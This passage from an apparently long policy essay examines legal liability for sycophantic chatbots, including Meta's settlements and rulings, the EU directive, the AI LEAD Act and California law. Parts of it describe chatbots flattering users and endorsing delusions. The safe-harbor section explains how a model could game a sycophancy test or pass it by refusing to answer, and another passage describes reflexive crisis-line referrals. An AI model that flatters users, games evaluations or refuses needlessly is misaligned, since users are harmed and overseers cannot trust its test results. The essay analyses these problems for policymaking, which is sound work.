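Parents can lift the time limits and night blocks, and neither applies to direct messages. Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours, hide like counts, and offer teenagers a feed that its algorithm does not personalize. An independent auditor will report on Meta's compliance. According to Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026), Meta has four months from when the settlement takes effect to introduce the new feed, six months for most other changes, and a year for the main age checks. It is therefore too early to know whether teenagers are better off.

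The link to TikTok and YouTube addresses the problem that teenagers can switch to another app if only one company restricts them. The last part of Meta's money is released only if TikTok and YouTube each adopt the restrictions and pay a matching amount, about $5.3 billion by Meta's figures, which include Texas. Meta has publicly urged them to join, but it saves billions if they refuse. TikTok and YouTube have little reason to accept unless they expect to lose more in court.

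Meta had a strong reason to settle. According to Verdict, Reuters had reported that the four states pressing consumer-protection claims at the trial would seek close to $200 billion in civil penalties. The settlement costs Meta $12.19 billion over ten years, which averages about $1.2 billion a year, or roughly 0.6% of its 2025 revenue. Meta owes this amount however it designs its products, so the payment gives it no further incentive to change them. Any further incentive comes from the courts' power to enforce the terms and from other lawsuits, since the settlement does not release claims by individuals or school districts, according to JURIST.

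Critics doubt that the changes address the source of the harm. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objects in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that many of the terms repeat state laws or features Meta already claimed to offer. Meta can keep using data on teenagers' behavior to hold their attention, and the non-personalized feed is optional. Jennifer King of Stanford points out in Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that endless scrolling also remains. A similar chatbot settlement might impose time limits, night blocks and alerts to parents while leaving the developer free to reward its model for winning users' approval.

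Other critics think the states obtained too much. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) describes concern that some terms would not survive constitutional review if a legislature or court had imposed them. Settling could therefore have an advantage in reducing sycophancy. OpenAI could agree to keep its model below a certain sycophancy score, whereas a judge who ordered it to do so would have to address its First Amendment objections.

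### What a judge would order in New Mexico

New Mexico did not join the settlement, because it had already taken Meta to trial. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading the public about the safety of its platforms. The jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks. They arrived at 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

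Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. He ruled that it had in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026), filed on August 6. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, of which $420 million will fund treatment for young people (Ortutay and Yu, 2026). In October, the state won a $25 billion penalty against Meta in a separate case over user data. Lawyers interviewed in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) expect an appeals court to reduce that penalty.

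Judge Biedscheid had to decide which individual features he could change, a question the K.G.M. jury didn't decide in a private tort suit for damages. He limited under-18s to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day. He banned most notifications at night and during school hours, and required Meta to hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them. He found that endless scrolling, autoplay and recommendations also contribute to compulsive use, but he didn't order Meta to change them. In his view, they determine how users see other people's posts, so such an order could violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also thought it unfair to put Meta at a disadvantage while its competitors kept the same features.

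The judge refused all of the state's requests about the algorithm, calling them "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable." A plaintiff who asked a court to order a less sycophantic model could address the vagueness objection by proposing a test and a target score. The constitutional objection would be harder to address, because the order would directly affect what the model writes.

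The judge ordered disclosure instead of changes to the algorithm. Meta must show under-18s a banner with links to safety information at least once a week. It must also show new teenage users a screen about safe use every day for their first 30 days. The judge wrote that accurate disclosure was essential "unless and until Meta eliminates the dangers" that he could not address directly, but he specified that the screens were not meant to frighten anyone or reduce engagement. Ibrahim and colleagues found that mild notices of this kind had little effect on people who were talking with a sycophantic chatbot. A court that is reluctant to regulate content may therefore require the same measure that developers would have chosen to save money.

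The order's one provision about chatbots requires Meta to prevent under-18s from having romantic or sexualized interactions with them. Meta had said in 2025 that it would train its chatbots to avoid such interactions. Meta expressed surprise that people did not use the chatbots as instructed, but the judge wrote that harmful uses were not only foreseeable but "reasonably expected." His finding does not bind California courts, but it shows how a judge might react to OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT.

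The order applies only in New Mexico. According to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), Meta has no deadline for introducing the new features and plans to appeal. The judge said Meta had already made significant improvements for teenagers while the case was pending, and he barred it from weakening them for five years. That bar may be a more reliable benefit of the lawsuit than the new features, since a company can otherwise drop a voluntary safeguard once attention fades.

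### Evidence from other industries

Economists have measured the effects of liability more carefully in older industries, where they can compare similar companies that faced different risks of being sued, or similar patients whose doctors did.

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied medical implants. Around 1990, after a small maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients whose implants had failed began suing DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. Suits over silicone breast implants followed. DuPont won nearly all of its cases, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants because the revenue was tiny compared with the cost of defending lawsuits. Patenting of implants fell by about a third relative to other medical devices, while patenting of the materials did not change significantly.

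That result counts against broad liability, but it applies to some AI companies more than others. OpenAI cannot abandon ChatGPT as easily as DuPont abandoned implants, since chatbots are its main business. A developer that licenses its model to a small companion app is much more like DuPont. If the app's users can sue the developer and the app has no money, the developer may stop supplying such apps, including careful ones. Developers have reason to worry about such suits, because Judge Conway ruled that Google could be liable as a component maker.

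Another study by Galasso and Luo, *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), suggests the opposite. In late 2009, newspapers reported that hospitals had given patients excessive radiation during CT scans. Makers of radiation equipment then patented and released more dose-reducing technology than would be expected from the record of comparable device makers. Galasso and Luo attribute this mainly to demand from hospitals and patients newly aware of the risk. The episode resembles OpenAI's response to the screenshots of April 2025, but it depended on buyers wanting the safer machine, whereas some of ChatGPT's customers demanded the return of GPT-4o.

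Research on doctors is relevant to whether developers will add precautions that protect themselves more than their users. For decades, active-duty members of the US military could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals, but their family members could. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared the two groups in *Defensive Medicine* (2019) and found that inpatient care was about 5% less intensive for patients who could not sue. They found no evidence that those patients fared worse, so the extra care for the others apparently served to protect doctors from lawsuits. A chatbot that gives a crisis line number whenever someone mentions sadness would be a close equivalent.

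But liability also seems to prevent some medical errors. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black examined five states that capped certain malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. Preventable hospital injuries rose in those states relative to states without new caps. Both findings can be true, since the threat of a lawsuit can produce both useful and useless precautions. Unlike developers, doctors make separate decisions about each patient and carry insurance that pays most claims. One change to a model affects millions of conversations, so any precaution, useful or not, would have much larger effects.

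Tobacco provides the best evidence on warnings. Congress required warnings on American cigarette packs starting in 1966. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the federal labeling law blocked many later claims for failure to warn, so the label gave the companies some legal protection. Stronger warnings can change behavior somewhat. Noel Brewer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 2,149 smokers to carry packs with either pictures of smoking's effects or text warnings for four weeks. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% in the text group. But a chatbot user warned about flattery is less likely to know what to do than a smoker who believes the warning on the pack.

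The tobacco companies' 1998 settlement with 46 states is a closer parallel to Meta's. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop advertising to children. The settlement also reduced their payments if they lost too much business to manufacturers that had not joined. Cigarette prices rose by 45 cents a pack almost immediately, which discouraged smoking, especially among the young. Chatbot developers would find it harder to reduce heavy use by passing on the cost of damages. Most people use ChatGPT for free, and subscribers generally pay a flat monthly fee, so longer conversations cost them nothing extra.

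## Legal rules that would favor redesign over disclaimers

A law that increases damages leads a developer to retrain its model only if retraining costs less than posting a warning, relying on the terms of use or having the chatbot refuse to discuss difficult subjects. Legislatures and courts can change the relative costs of these options, and a European law that takes effect in December 2026 goes furthest in doing so.

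### Europe's product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member countries have until the same date to write it into national law. Harm from GPT-4o in 2025 therefore falls under the older directive of 1985. An update can bring an older product under the new rules if it changes the product substantially, for instance by altering its performance in a way that makes it more dangerous and that the company's first risk assessment did not foresee. An update like the one OpenAI released in April 2025 might qualify, though one that only reduced sycophancy probably would not.

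The directive removes most of the legal value of a disclaimer. Companies cannot use a contract to limit their liability to an injured person. According to one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A court may still reduce or refuse damages if the injured person was at fault, so a developer could argue that a user was careless to ignore a warning.

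Software counts as a product even if it runs on the company's computers, so OpenAI could not avoid the directive by calling ChatGPT a service. The directive also covers medically recognized damage to psychological health, but not purely financial loss or the loss of a friendship. If the man with the suspicious neighbors spent three weeks in a hospital with psychosis, he could claim compensation for the psychosis without showing a bodily injury or a special relationship with the developer.

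Several rules would make his case easier to prove:

- If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the developer must disclose relevant evidence, which can include new documents compiled from its records.
- If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.
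- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely.

The developer can try to rebut each presumption. The presumption about typical harm will not help the first plaintiffs much, because it depends mainly on similar cases, and no court has yet found that delusions are a typical harm from sycophancy.

As under California's consumer-expectations test, the plaintiff does not have to propose a safer design. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. It is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a developer can release an improved version without conceding that the earlier one was defective.

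Developers can still argue that EU law does not treat information as a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective even though it told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A developer could compare a chatbot's bad reply to that article. The man would answer that he is suing over a tendency of the whole model. The new directive's recitals give him some support, since they list AI systems as software and refer to an expectation that companies will design algorithms to prevent hazardous behavior.

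National law determines how much a claimant would receive. European courts generally award less than American juries and rarely add punitive damages, so a developer might find its total liability too small to justify an expensive redesign. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in September 2025. As of August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill's status as introduced. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create federal claims for negligent design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. It defines "design" to include fine-tuning, the choice of training data and unexpected system behaviors, so a developer could not avoid liability by arguing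 that nobody had told the model to flatter people.

The bill defines harm to include emotional distress and "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person." That might cover a user whom a chatbot turned against his sister, even if he never became ill. It probably would not cover ordinary flattery. A developer would object that the phrase is too vague to apply to speech.

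| | EU directive | AI LEAD Act | California now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a chatbot a product? | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| Delusions without bodily injury | Covered if medically recognized | Apparently covered | Covered in limited situations |
| Must the plaintiff prove a safer design? | No | Yes for negligent design, unless the design is manifestly unreasonable | No |
| Can a warning excuse a bad design? | No | Not specified | Not by itself, but jurors may consider it |
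| Waivers in the terms of use | Void | Unenforceable | Enforceable against some negligence claims |

The AI LEAD Act would limit companies' use of waivers more than their reliance on warnings. It would make terms unenforceable if they waive rights, restrict where or how users can sue, or unreasonably limit liability. Its rule on alternative designs follows section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third)*, but it has no equivalent of comment l, which stops a warning from replacing a reasonably safe design. A judge could therefore decide that a warning banner made a sycophantic chatbot reasonably safe. Congress could prevent this by adding a one-sentence equivalent of comment l to the bill.

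Another objection, raised in Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, is that the bill could violate due process because it would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law even if the harm came earlier. Retroactive liability would compensate more people, but it cannot deter conduct that has already happened, so dropping it would weaken the bill's incentives only slightly.

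### Whether Congress will override state claims

Congress could also weaken the incentive by overriding state tort law. In 2025 it considered a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. According to an analysis posted by the Senate Commerce Committee, the moratorium would have shielded AI companies from all accountability under state law, despite a clause that appeared to preserve civil liability. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

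The main bills of 2026 are narrower. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, whereas sycophancy harms people one at a time, in separate conversations. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in a House committee.

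Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, apparently would not block damages claims like the Raines'. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that it "preserves the role of state common law on liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

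The draft might affect whether a court can order a company to withdraw a model. Stanciuc reports that it lets the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model and bars any other agency or official from suspending one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes a narrower limit, which stops state courts only from suspending models on catastrophic-risk grounds. If he is right, a California judge could still order OpenAI to withdraw a model because it feeds users' delusions. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's preemption wording.

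A third proposal, the draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would override some state laws but preserve "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law," according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. The bill's sponsors had not formally introduced it when Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* judged it unlikely to advance in its current form.

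### California's two statutes

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time for a break. They must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

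An operator can meet most of SB 243's duties with notices and referrals. The suicide protocol may require changes to the model, but the statute does not prohibit a chatbot from affirming a user's delusion that his neighbors are signaling to each other. The statute leaves other legal duties in place, so a company that posts every required notice can still be liable for a defective design.

The *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model state law drafted by the children's advocacy group Fairplay, would regulate design more directly. It requires safety by design for features reasonably likely to cause psychiatric injury, compulsive use or emotional dependence in minors. A developer could not satisfy that rule with a reminder, but could do so by excluding minors, as Character.AI did from open-ended chat, and leave the model unchanged for adults.

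AB 316, also in force since January 2026, bars developers from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm. Developers could otherwise have used that excuse whether they redesigned the model or only posted a disclaimer, so the rule makes doing nothing slightly more expensive without favoring either response.

### A safe harbor for models that pass a test

A legislature could create a safe harbor that bars design claims over sycophancy if the model scores below a published threshold. Under present law, a developer that releases version B can still lose a lawsuit to one of the few users whose false beliefs that version endorses. A safe harbor would reward the developer for the improvement and let it know in advance how much improvement was enough. However, in the earlier numerical example, the redesign would cost more than the disclaimer even if it ended all liability. A safe harbor would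 therefore work better in a state that also stopped disclaimers from defeating claims.

The developer might train its model to pass the test without making it much safer. Suppose the threshold allows a model to endorse false beliefs in 10% of test dialogues. A model could do so in only 9% of short dialogues and still endorse 30% of users' false beliefs after a month of conversation. The injured users would have no design claim, and the developer would have no legal reason to improve the model. A model could also pass by contradicting everyone or refusing to talk, so the standard would need separate limits on how often a model wrongly contradicts users or refuses to answer.

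Evaluators could make this harder by keeping the test dialogues secret, replacing them often and including very long conversations. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act is a possible model for keeping standards current. It would require independent evaluators to get a license and to explain how their methods will keep pace with new models. They would lose the license if technology made those methods obsolete.

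Frequent testing could burden small developers, and large ones might welcome a standard their rivals cannot afford to meet. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by covering only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents this as a way to spare smaller innovators needless paperwork. A similar exemption would make less sense for sycophancy, because a small companion app can harm each user as badly as ChatGPT. A public agency could instead run the test for small companies at little or no charge.

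A presumption would give the developer less certainty than complete immunity, but it would be safer because a bad test would do less damage. A passing score would count as evidence that the design was reasonable, and the plaintiff could rebut it by showing that the model behaved much worse in conversations like his. The U.S. Senate's AI LEAD Act similarly treats compliance with safety rules as something a court may consider but not as a complete defense.

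### A rule that disclaimers never defeat design claims

States could adopt comment l by statute and bar companies from using a warning or contract term to defeat a claim over a design they could reasonably have made safer. In the numerical example, the redesign becomes cheaper than the disclaimer once the disclaimer no longer defeats any claims. Courts would also not have to choose a sycophancy score.

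Critics could object that companies will stop warning people if warnings bring no legal benefit. But a developer that gives no warning would still face failure-to-warn claims, so it would have a reason to keep the banner. A harder objection is that some adults want an affectionate, agreeable companion and might reasonably accept the risk. The man with the suspicious neighbors could consent to warmth, but he could not meaningfully consent to a delusion he would be unable to recognize. A legislature could let developers offer a more affectionate style to adults who ask for it, as long as the model doesn't endorse dangerous false beliefs.

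The rule would also need to cover arguments about the user's fault. Otherwise a developer could lose the argument that its disclaimer made the model safe, but still persuade jurors that the user was mostly at fault for ignoring the disclaimer. A statute could bar jurors from treating a user's disregard of a general notice as fault, while still letting them consider deliberate attempts to get around a safeguard.

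### Protection for internal safety tests

Lawmakers could encourage testing by keeping a developer's results out of lawsuits. Congress did something similar for medicine in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which shields certain analyses of medical errors from most litigation. Patients can still obtain their medical records, and chatbot users could still use their transcripts.

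Plaintiffs need the developer's tests as well as their own chat transcripts. If they cannot obtain the tests, fewer of them will win, and leaving the model unchanged becomes cheaper for the developer. By contrast, European Union law presumes that a product was defective if the company withholds relevant evidence.

A rule narrower than a complete privilege could bar punitive damages based on a test if the developer promptly published the result and fixed the problem within a set time. Plaintiffs could still use the test to prove a defect. This would reward developers for acting on bad results, whereas a complete privilege would also protect those that ignored them. Even the narrower rule may add little incentive to test, because avoiding tests already does little to protect a developer.

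Outside testing is another solution. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recommends a safe harbor for independent researchers, which would make more evidence available.

### Court-ordered design changes

An injunction can require a redesign even if a disclaimer would be cheaper. Chapman and colleagues reviewed nearly 100 remedies from earlier settlements and court orders, including tobacco and privacy cases, and concluded that damages alone are unlikely to make technology much safer, because large companies can easily afford them. Four of the eight authors work for Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs suing OpenAI. Its director, Meetali Jain, wants remedies that move companies away from designs centered on "engagement maximization or sycophancy," according to a Tech Justice Law Project press release.

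The framework combines safer default settings and bans on unsafe features with an independent monitor who can audit the company. It also recommends user surveys and "universal holdout" experiments, in which a company withholds its product changes from a small group of users so that researchers can compare them with everyone else. A holdout could show whether a series of chatbot updates that each looked harmless had together made the model more sycophantic. Chapman and colleagues warn that some common remedies, including employee training with no other requirements, may accomplish little.

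A judge could apply this to sycophancy by forbidding OpenAI to reward its models for thumbs-up clicks, ordering it to turn off memory by default, or setting a maximum score on a sycophancy test that the monitor runs. The ban on rewarding clicks would be the easiest to verify, but OpenAI could get much the same effect by rewarding something else that goes with user approval, such as longer conversations. Because a maximum score targets the result, it would be harder to evade but also more open to a First Amendment challenge.

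Companies can object that judges do not know how to design software. When New Mexico asked for changes to Instagram and Facebook, Meta called the demands unworkable and threatened to withdraw its services from the state, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*. An order could also keep a test in force long after newer models had made it obsolete. A monitor can reduce both problems by proposing new tests as models change. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court allowed judges to modify a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces, when circumstances change significantly.

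A better-drafted court order would still face the constitutional objection and would not bind the defendant's competitors. A settlement like Meta's with the states can ease both problems. Plaintiffs who want a less sycophantic model may therefore have a better chance if they negotiate for a maximum sycophancy score, an outside monitor and regular retesting than if they ask a judge to impose them.
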